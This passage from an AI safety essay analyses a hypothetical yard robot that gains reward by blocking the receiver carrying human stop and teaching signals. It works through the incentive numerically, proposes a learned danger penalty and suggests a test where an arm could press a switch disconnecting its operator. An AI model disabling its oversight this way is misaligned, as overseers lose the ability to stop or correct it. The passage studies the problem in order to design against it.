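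This design relies on people choosing the right control, possibly within half a second. A sensible rule would be to stop first and label afterwards. The design also protects only the stop channel. The robot still gains from avoiding the teaching control, and if both signals arrive through the same receiver, blocking one blocks the other. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends building stop and override mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop, where it can't tamper with them. The robot would still have an incentive to interfere.

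A learned penalty could also deal with the incentive. The software would use the takeovers to estimate how dangerous the short route is, and subtract that estimate from the robot's reward for taking it, whether or not anyone steps in. If the estimate is 0.5, the short route is worth 0.5 and blocking the receiver first is worth 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. The long route is then the best option, and blocking gains nothing because the penalty for the danger from the forklifts applies either way.

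The estimate has to come only from trips on which the receiver worked. Otherwise the data will contain no takeovers after the robot blocks the receiver, and the software will treat blocking it as a way to make the yard safe. Leike and colleagues suggest explicitly teaching the agent that disabling an interruption mechanism is bad, which would help as long as the lesson carries over to mechanisms the agent hasn't seen.

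Methods that learn costs from takeovers or labels, such as RLSF and Saunders and colleagues' Blocker, have most of the parts needed to test for this conflict, but their experiments never gave the agent a way to disable its supervision. The off-switch grid does, and *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) includes that grid among its tests, but the paper's agents don't learn from human corrections. A useful next experiment would train a robot arm on takeovers, place a harmless switch within its reach that disconnects the operator's controls, and count how often the arm learns to press it.
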